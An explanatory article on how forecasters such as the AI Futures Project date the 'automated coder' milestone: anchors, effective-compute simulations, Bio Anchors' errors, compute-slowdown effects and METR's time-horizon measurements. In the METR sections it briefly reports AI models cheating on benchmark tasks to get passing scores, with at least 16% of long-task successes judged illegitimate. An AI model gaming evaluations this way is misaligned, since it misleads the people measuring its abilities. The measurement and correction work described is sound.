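# Anchoring methods for forecasting the automated coder and how their results are combined

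## What the automated coder is and what it means to anchor a forecast

An automated coder is an AI system so good at software engineering that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than lose the AI. The term comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The group treats this as the first big milestone on the way to much more powerful systems, because AI companies write a lot of software to build better AI. An AI that can do all of that work should speed up the development of its successors, so the group's dates for every later milestone depend heavily on the date of this one.

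Forecasters can't directly measure how far away the automated coder is. Instead, they choose an anchor, which is a measurable quantity that rises as AI improves. They judge what value it will have when the automated coder arrives, then extend the trend until it reaches that value. Judging the right value is hard and requires a clear idea of what the automated coder is.

### The firing test

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say the automated coder exists once the leading AI company, if it had to choose, "would rather fire its human software engineers" than write code without AI. By this definition, the company must be better off with AI and no software engineers than with its engineers and no AI to write code.

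The comparison is between what engineers can do by hand and what the AI can do on its own, and it leaves out what the real company does with both. Suppose a company's engineers finish 100 projects a month by hand and 400 with AI tools. If the AI could finish only 30 on its own, the company would choose the engineers over the AI, and the AI is not an automated coder. If the AI could finish 120 on its own, it is an automated coder, even if engineers and AI together now finish 1,500 and the company has no intention of firing anyone. The milestone can therefore be reached without layoffs, which makes employment figures a poor guide to whether it has been.

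The AI Futures Model, the group's simulation of AI progress, uses a more concrete version of the test. An automated coder, working alone on at most 5% of the company's computing power, would get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without any AI.

Only the software engineers leave in this thought experiment. Researchers stay, as do the people who decide what products to build. An AI can therefore qualify as an automated coder even if it still needs a researcher to tell it which experiment to set up.

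### Neighbouring milestones

The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts used a different milestone, the superhuman coder, which readers often confuse with the automated coder. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) describe it as a system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. Together, the copies would produce roughly 900 times as much as a staff of the same size in which everyone matched the best engineer.

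The group calls the superhuman coder only "somewhat stronger" than the automated coder despite the 900-fold gap in output, probably because closing that gap would take little time. Once AI can do a task at all, it quickly gets cheaper and faster at it. Lifland's median estimate was that going from human cost and speed to 30 times better on both would take about seven months, though his range ran from one month to four years. Dates for the superhuman coder should therefore be somewhat later than dates for the automated coder, and comparisons between 2025 and 2026 forecasts have to allow for that.

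The superhuman AI researcher is a further step beyond the automated coder. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly at the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The test has the same form as the automated coder's, but the AI has to beat the best researchers anywhere, not just the engineers the company actually employs. The work also differs, because a researcher has to choose which directions to pursue, pick the experiments worth running and learn from the results, skills the group calls research taste.

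Skill at coding does not guarantee skill at research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported a test of whether recent AI models could discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was an early result based on a single technique, so the 15% does not measure research ability in general. But Owen and Bye accept that AI can already do software engineering tasks relevant to AI research, and that contrast is why the two milestones have separate dates.

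The AI Futures Project uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for a stage beyond both, when AI matches or beats the best human experts on nearly every kind of cognitive work. The group means this stage when it plots its forecasts for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

### Two hard cases

Some companies already use AI to write more than 90% of their code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months. Does such a company have an automated coder?

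A high share of AI-written code does not show that a company has an automated coder. The test is whether the AI could do the work without the engineers, and the share only measures how much it writes while they are there. If the engineers decide how the pieces fit together and catch the AI's mistakes, and the AI cannot do this itself, the work would fall apart without them, and the company would rather go back to writing code by hand than lose them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes something like this situation. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes him as saying that with Claude writing 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, since each has more leverage.

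The share of code written by AI is a poor measure even of how much the AI helps. Amodei said that teams had become roughly ten times as productive. The guess on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was that a 90% share meant a gain of less than two times, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. Since the share is compatible with both figures, it cannot settle whether the AI could do the work alone.

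A large productivity gain would not settle it either. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post pointed out that however much an AI multiplies engineers' output, it still produces nothing when there are no engineers. By definition, an AI that *only* multiplies human effort is not an automated coder, so any forecast that starts from productivity gains needs a further argument that the gains come from AI doing whole tasks by itself.

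The other awkward case is an AI that can do every coding task but costs more than a human. It is not a superhuman coder, because Lifland and Jurkovic wanted one to be far cheaper than humans. Even when measuring how long a task an AI could handle, they counted only tasks it completed at least as quickly and cheaply as a person.

For the automated coder, the answer depends on how much more the AI costs. A company would prefer its engineers to an AI that merely matched their output for twice the money. But a per-task price leaves out how quickly AI labour can expand. A company can double the number of copies overnight, which it could not do with its engineering staff even in a year, and a company in a race might well pay extra for that. At some price it no longer could, because the coders would use up the computing power it needs for training and experiments. The 5% limit in the AI Futures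 Model roughly marks that point. An AI can therefore be wasteful on many individual tasks and still count as an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expect the automated coder to arrive at a somewhat lower coding speedup than their model implies, because the model doesn't account for companies using AI inefficiently.

### Present value, growth rate, threshold

No company will run the firing test, so forecasters need a stand-in for it. Every anchored forecast has three parts: the anchor's current value, its growth rate, and the threshold, which is the value the forecaster expects the anchor to have when the automated coder arrives.

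With steady exponential growth, the three parts give a date by simple arithmetic. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting that factor equal to the threshold divided by the present value, and solving for *t*, gives

time left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Suppose an anchor is at 3, doubles every 6 months and has a threshold of 96. The threshold is 32 times the current value, which is five doublings, so the milestone is 30 months away.

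The formula is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold. If the threshold in this example should have been 192, twice as high, the answer increases by one doubling, from 30 months to 36. If the doubling time is 9 months instead of 6, the answer becomes 45 months. An error in the doubling time scales the whole wait, while an error in the threshold has to be enormous to matter as much. Some threshold errors are that large, because the threshold is usually the input with the least data behind it.

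The threshold can shift with a forecaster's impressions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, lowered his threshold for one anchor, the length of task that an AI can complete, from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If task length grows exponentially with the four-month doubling time he was using, this change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

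Forecasters call a trend superexponential when its doubling times get shorter over time. Lifland and Jurkovic gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In the invented example, that would cut the wait from 30 months to about 25. The difference grows quickly with the number of doublings left, so the choice between steady and superexponential growth matters most for anchors that are still far from their threshold.

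### The three anchors and the common scale

The AI Futures Project now uses three anchors. The first, task time horizon, is the length of task that an AI can complete with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons, and both Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast and the original AI Futures Model relied on them. The second, coding uplift, is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, so 1x means no speedup. It has been the favourite anchor of Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead since August 2026. The third, revenue, is the annualised income of the leading AI developer, and the same three forecasters added it in August.

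The AI Futures Model uses each anchor to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an automated coder, then works out when AI will be that capable from projections of computing power and research progress. It does not extrapolate each anchor directly over time, because the anchors are measured in minutes, speedup factors and dollars, which cannot be added together, and none of them need keep growing at a constant monthly rate.

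The usual scale for capability is effective compute, which accounts for both the amount of calculation used to train a model and the efficiency of the training methods. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) writes it as the product *C*(*t*)*S*(*t*), where *C* is training compute and *S* is the efficiency gain from better algorithms. A company that trains with ten times the compute of a reference date, using methods six times as efficient, has sixty times the effective compute.

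Measuring effective compute requires a separate measure of capability. To say that a new method is six times as efficient, one has to know how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same capability. The AI Futures Project also doubts that a single figure for training compute still determines how capable a model is. For these reasons its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In the group's model, the ECI is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the group put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year.

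### Reading the dates

All of the inputs are uncertain, so forecasters give each one a range of plausible values with probabilities attached. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates the date, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of dates. The median is the date with half the probability before it and half after. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile, which has a tenth of the probability before it, to the 90th, which has nine tenths before it.

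These spreads are lopsided. In August 2026 Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030. His 10th percentile was June 2027, about two and a half years earlier, and his 90th percentile was October 2070, about forty years later. One reason, the AI Futures Project told a reader, is that growth in compute and the human workforce slows over time in the model, so if the milestone does not come soon, the remaining probability is spread over many years.

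With a spread like that, the most likely year can be well before the median. This confused many readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario that they took for a prediction of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Forecasters often endorse different dates from the ones their simulations produce. To reach an all-things-considered forecast, a forecaster adjusts the simulation's output for whatever the model leaves out. In April 2025, the two models that Lifland and Jurkovic built gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his all-things-considered forecast was 2030.

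Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have all assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it down, for example. A median of January 2030 therefore means a 50% chance that the automated coder will exist by then if that assumption holds. If a forecaster also thought there was a 30% chance of a slowdown that would certainly push the milestone past that date, the overall chance would be 35%.

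Before August the group was inconsistent about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming no slowdowns. Lifland's median moved from mid-2030 in April to January 2030 in August, and it is hard to say how much of that shift, if any, comes from the cleaner definition rather than from news about AI.

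## How compute and algorithmic progress turn a capability level into a date

After using an anchor to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder would need, forecasters must project how fast effective compute will grow. The AI Futures Model does this the same way for all three anchors, by simulating an AI company that uses its own AI for part of its research. An error in the simulation therefore moves the dates from all three anchors together.

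### One turn of the loop

The simulation advances in small time steps. At each step, the company has some computing power, some human staff and an AI of a certain capability. The model calculates how much research they get done together, how much more efficient the training methods become, and how capable the next AI is. That AI does more of the work in the next step. The automated coder arrives when effective compute passes the level set by the anchor.

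The forecasters enter projections for computing power and staff numbers, which the loop does not affect. Both grow quickly until about 2030 and more slowly afterwards. In a simplified version of the model that Thomas Kwa of METR built, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and its growth then slows from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. In the full model, the company splits its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders.

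The anchor comes in at the next stage, which covers coding. The model represents coding as a range of tasks of increasing difficulty. As the logarithm of effective compute rises, the share of tasks that AI can do follows a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that levels off towards a ceiling. The AI Futures Project sets the ceiling slightly above 100%, at 105% by default, so that the curve crosses 100% at a definite level of effective compute. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would remain better at some coding tasks forever. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

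Forecasters need three inputs to set this curve: how much AI speeds up coding today, how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, and the capability level at which AI can do all of them. A time horizon or revenue anchor gives that level directly. With the uplift anchor, forecasters instead enter how fast the coding speedup is growing and calculate the level from the curve.

The model then adds up human and AI labour on each task:

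*G* = human labour + *η* × compute spent on AI coders

Here *η* is the AI's output per unit of compute. It is zero until the AI can do the task and grows with effective compute after that. To combine the tasks into total coding labour, the model uses a formula from economics called constant elasticity of substitution:

*L* = (average of *G*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

Because ρ is negative, the tasks with the least labour affect the total most, and a surplus on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Suppose engineers spread one unit of labour evenly over all tasks, so that *L* = 1. If AI then takes over half the tasks and does them in unlimited quantity, the engineers can double their labour on the rest, and *L* rises to (½ × 2⁻²)^(−½), or about 2.8. If AI takes over nine tenths of the tasks, *L* rises to about 32.

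A project with 32 times the labour does not finish 32 times as fast, since some steps have to wait for others. The model therefore raises *L* to a power of about 0.5, which turns the 32-fold gain into a gain of less than sixfold. It combines the result, *M*, with computing power to find how many experiments the company gets through:

*X* = (*a* × *K*^r + (1 − *a*) × *M*^r)^(1/r), with r ≈ −0.15

*K* is the compute available for experiments, raised to the power 0.65 because extra compute also has diminishing returns, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. With *r* slightly below zero, more coders always help, but even infinitely many could not exceed the limit set by the company's chips.

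Progress also depends on choosing good experiments, so the model multiplies *X* by the company's average research taste to get its total research effort, *R*. AI raises this average by replacing the researchers it has overtaken, starting with the weakest. The effect is small at first and matters most after the automated coder arrives.

Research effort improves software efficiency, *S*, according to a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

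d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by *S* gives a percentage growth rate of *R*/*S*^β. When β is positive, progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out. With β = 0.5, for example, a company whose software has become four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to maintain the same percentage growth. Multiplying *S* by training compute gives the new effective compute, and the loop starts again.

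The group's April 2025 forecast left out these diminishing returns. In that model, an AI that permanently doubled research effort would have doubled the pace of progress forever. When the group replaced the model in December 2025, the date for the superhuman coder under Lifland's inputs became as much as five years later. Adding diminishing returns and assuming less help from AI before full automation accounted for about two years of the delay. Projecting slower growth in compute and staff added another year, and treating experiment compute as an input added one more. The group says these changes to the model affected its views more than new evidence about AI did.

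### From effective compute to index points

The AI Futures Project's straight-line link between the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of effective compute amounts to this formula:

ECI = 161 + *k* × log₁₀(effective compute ÷ effective compute in August 2026)

The constant *k* is the number of points the index gains from a tenfold increase in effective compute. The group sets it so that the index rises by 15 points a year at the August 2026 growth rate. If that rate is tenfold a year, *k* is 15. Kwa's simplified model starts with software efficiency growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together, which would make *k* about 13.5.

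Suppose an anchor puts the automated coder at 206 points, a figure invented for this example. That is 45 points above the August level, which would take three years at 15 points a year. If growth changes after the first year, the total becomes four years at a slower 10 points a year, or two and a half if help from AI raises growth to 20. The simulation estimates which of these is more likely.

The straight line is an assumption. The group sets its position and slope from present-day data, so the calibration does not test whether a tenfold increase in compute will add as many points at an index score of 200 as it does at 161. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, also moved to a Bayesian statistical model on 4 November 2026, so the August figures may not be directly comparable with later scores.

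### Two corrections in August 2026

To use an anchor such as task length, the group has to convert a trend over time into a trend over effective compute, so it needs to know how fast effective compute is growing now. Until August 2026, it used the growth rate from a hypothetical history in which humans did all the research, because this was easier to simulate. As AI began to speed up research noticeably, that shortcut made the forecasts too early.

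For example, suppose task length doubles three times a year and the automated coder is nine doublings away. If effective compute grows tenfold a year with AI's help, those nine doublings will take three tenfold increases. A forecaster who assumes the rate without AI's help, say eightfold a year, will calculate that they take only 2.7 tenfold increases. The simulation then grows effective compute at the true tenfold rate, so it reaches the automated coder after 2.7 years instead of three, nearly four months early. The AI Futures Project no longer uses this shortcut.

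The other correction adds a delay between finding a better training method and having a better AI. The earlier model applied each software improvement immediately to the company's existing AI. The company actually has to train a new AI to benefit, so the simulation now includes the leading AI's training run. This makes very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. It matters less before that point, because a delay of some months is small compared with a wait of several years.

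Some inputs are still rough. The compute and staff projections in use in August dated from the previous December, and Halstead said he had since come to expect more investment in computing power. The model also has no separate term for training data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data properly would probably push the dates back a little.

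### A simpler model of the same process

The full model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to tell what drives its results. Kwa's version for METR has eight and comes down to two equations:

*f* = σ(*v* × (log *E* − log *E*½))

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

In the first equation, *f* is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, σ is the logistic function, *E* is effective compute and *E*½ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks. In the second equation, *L* is human labour and *C* is compute. Humans work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labour on the rest, and automating nine tenths multiplies it by ten. These gains are smaller than the 2.8 and 32 in the full model because Kwa assumes that extra labour on one task cannot make up at all for a shortage on another.

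The parameter *v* determines how quickly automation spreads. Across Kwa's range for *v*, effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Getting from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 steps of that size on the logistic scale. With *v* near the middle of the range, that requires a millionfold increase in effective compute, which takes a little over five years at 13-fold growth a year. Kwa guessed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, and the model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

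The results depend most on *v* and β. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median moves only to 2034. The split between labour and compute matters less, because both are growing fast. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

That is a strong conclusion for a model whose parameter values are, in Kwa's words, "basically educated guesses". The simpler model shows that the date does not depend on the full model's finer details. But both models use the same logistic curve and equation for software progress, so any error in those would affect both. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did little of this work before 2025.

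### Bio Anchors

Forecasters were estimating how much compute an AI milestone needs, and projecting when that much would be available, before the AI Futures Model. The best-known earlier example is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, which can now be checked against six years of developments. It estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. There was no useful trend in AI capabilities to extrapolate, so the report based the compute requirement on biology.

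For its central estimates, the report assumed a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain, and calculated the cost of training it:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the computation the network does per second of human-equivalent activity. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how many seconds of activity it takes to find out whether an attempt went well. The remaining terms give the number of attempts needed, which grows with the number of adjustable parameters, *P*. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible for *H*. Since the compute requirement is proportional to *H*, raising *H* from a second to a year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million.

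She therefore kept several hypotheses and gave each a probability:

| Hypothesis | What sets the compute requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation done by a human brain while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
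| Long horizon | Neural network, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the above | 10% |

The hypotheses gave very different compute estimates. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives medians of about 10²⁸ basic arithmetic operations for the lifetime hypothesis, and 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ for the short, medium and long horizons. Cotra ruled out anything below 10²³ operations, roughly what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. She reasoned that if so little were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI.

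She averaged the distributions using these weights, then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when the required compute would become affordable. Her median was around 2050. In the "none of these" case, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

### Adding automation

Bio Anchors did not model AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added this feedback in 2023. In his central estimate, automating all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much compute as automating a fifth of them. In the model, as AI advances from a fifth of tasks to all of them, it does a growing share of software and chip research and attracts more investment, so progress accelerates. The added feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026).

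Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extended the idea to the whole economy. Its three parts model AI development, the share of tasks automated at a given level of effective compute, and the resulting increase in economic output, which can fund more AI development. With its median settings, GATE forecasts artificial general intelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Model leaves out this wider economic feedback, as well as AI's contribution to designing and making chips. It keeps the gradual automation of research but bases its compute requirement on trends in AI itself instead of Cotra's brain-based approach, which Davidson and Epoch had kept.

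### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

By 2026 most forecasters in the field expected human-level AI well before 2050, and an Astral Codex Ten review examined why Bio Anchors had forecast it so late. The review drew on John Crox's comparison of Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI data. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices. Their big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this led them to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

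Such an error can shift a forecast by years when the required increase in effective compute is large. Twelve tenfold increases take almost 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms shortens the time to about 13 years, so that one input accounts for most of the error. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

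Cotra based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then chose a slower rate, partly because researchers can improve results on a narrow benchmark more directly than on transformative AI. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few big gains left to find, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

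The biological hypotheses, which had attracted much of the criticism, turned out to matter less. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if only the medium horizon hypothesis is kept, because the high and low estimates roughly cancel out. This balance was partly luck. The medians for the short and long horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, or nine years of growth at 3.6-fold a year, so a less balanced set of hypotheses would have moved the date a lot.

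The model was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typically forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that it should have used ranges rather than single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. The AI Futures Model uses ranges.

The AI Futures Model is also less vulnerable to the main error in Bio Anchors, which was underestimating algorithmic progress. Bio Anchors required a fixed number of operations, so the underestimate made that requirement seem further away. The AI Futures Model derives its requirement from current trends. If effective compute is growing faster than the forecasters think, each doubling of task length or revenue must also take more effective compute than they think, and the two errors cancel as long as growth stays steady. If investment in chips slows, the errors no longer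 cancel, and the forecast depends on how much of today's progress comes from chips and how much from better algorithms, which is still very uncertain.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied this problem for time horizon. They assumed that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which themselves need compute. After a few months of adjustment, this gives

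growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if γ stayed constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizon. Compute matters twice here, because a company with fewer new chips trains smaller models and also runs fewer of the experiments that improve its algorithms.

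Two steady trends are weak evidence that one causes the other, so Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether γ is constant. They used two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models that differ in size but share training methods. If the theory is right, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line for each family, with the same slope. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for Meta's use of the same amount of data to train large and small Llama models.

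This supports the idea that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies time horizon by a constant factor, at least over the roughly four orders of magnitude tested. The support is limited because there were only two families, most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the lines flattened slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the result decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending plans, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, a four-year delay. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the lines is real, the delays are even longer. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability,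 the delay grows from two years to seven.

The same data give a central estimate of 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year, close to the 3-fold in Alexander's review, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The forecast of long delays depends on leaving out research labour. In the basic version, only compute improves algorithms, which rules out a feedback loop in which AI speeds up software research on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring makes little difference. AI labour could matter much more because it can grow far faster than any company's staff.

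How much AI coders could offset a slowdown in chips depends on how much labour contributes to research, and estimates of that vary widely. For the version with human researchers, Whitfill and colleagues used an estimate that labour accounts for about 67% of the combined contribution of labour and compute at OpenAI. METR's simplified model puts it between 12% and 35%. At 67%, AI coders could make up for much of the slowdown if they were already doing most of the coding when it began. They could make up for much less in METR's range, and the forecast date for the automated coder could be much later if it doesn't arrive before the slowdown.

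## Task time horizon and benchmark trends as anchors

Task time horizon was the AI Futures Project's main anchor until August 2026. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Most benchmark scores stop at 100%, so a forecaster can't extend a trend past that point. Task length has no ceiling, so a forecaster can talk about an AI that completes a year's work even though nobody has written a test that long.

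### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI will get. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the time its own testers took.

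The AI then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which the AI got a passing score by cheating, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person *T* hours:

chance of success = σ(*a* − *b* × log₂ *T*)

Here σ is again the logistic function, *a* reflects how capable the AI is, and *b* is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it reaches 80%.

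Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 1.2 hours. This tenfold gap means that its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third, so Opus 4.6 should succeed on roughly 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

These percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

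A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. The people in the comparison start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an engineer who already knew the code would probably need less time than METR's figure.

### The trend and its precision

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the same seven-month doubling time for the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days since 2024. The 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend.

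| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

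The last interval is so wide because the test had few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. To locate the 50% point, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of it, including many that the AI fails. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The curve is also shallow, so if the success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, the estimated horizon would double to 24 hours. The test has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so about three tasks make that much difference.

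The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Cheating is another problem. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

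The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis moved the doubling time by more than 10%. This is because an error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length, which ErnestScribbler could not test. This could happen if, for example, METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people.

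The choice of tasks matters more. METR's old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and its new set gave 131 days, mainly because time horizon estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Across twelve doublings, the 34-day difference adds up to more than a year.

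### From the trend to a date

Forecasters generally extrapolate the 80% horizon, since a company could hardly replace its engineers with an AI that fails half the time. This horizon also falls in a range where METR has more tasks.

Suppose the 80% horizon was 1.2 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months. Counting 2,000 hours as a year of work, steady exponential growth gives these dates:

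| Threshold | Doublings needed | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 10.7 | 43 | September 2029 |
| 3 work-years | 12.3 | 49 | March 2030 |
| 125 work-years | 17.7 | 71 | January 2032 |

Raising the threshold 125-fold delays the milestone by only 28 months. With the long-run doubling time of seven months, the same thresholds give dates from May 2032 to June 2036. Starting from the 50% horizon of 12 hours would require 3.3 fewer doublings and make every date in the table 13 months earlier.

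These dates assume a constant pace, which the AI Futures Model does not.

### Which horizon would an automated coder have?

Nobody knows what time horizon on METR's test would correspond to an automated coder, and possibly none does. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting the same milestone on the same test, but their central estimates of the required horizon were ten years and a month and a half, respectively. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. In early 2026, the AI Futures Model's median was about 125 years.

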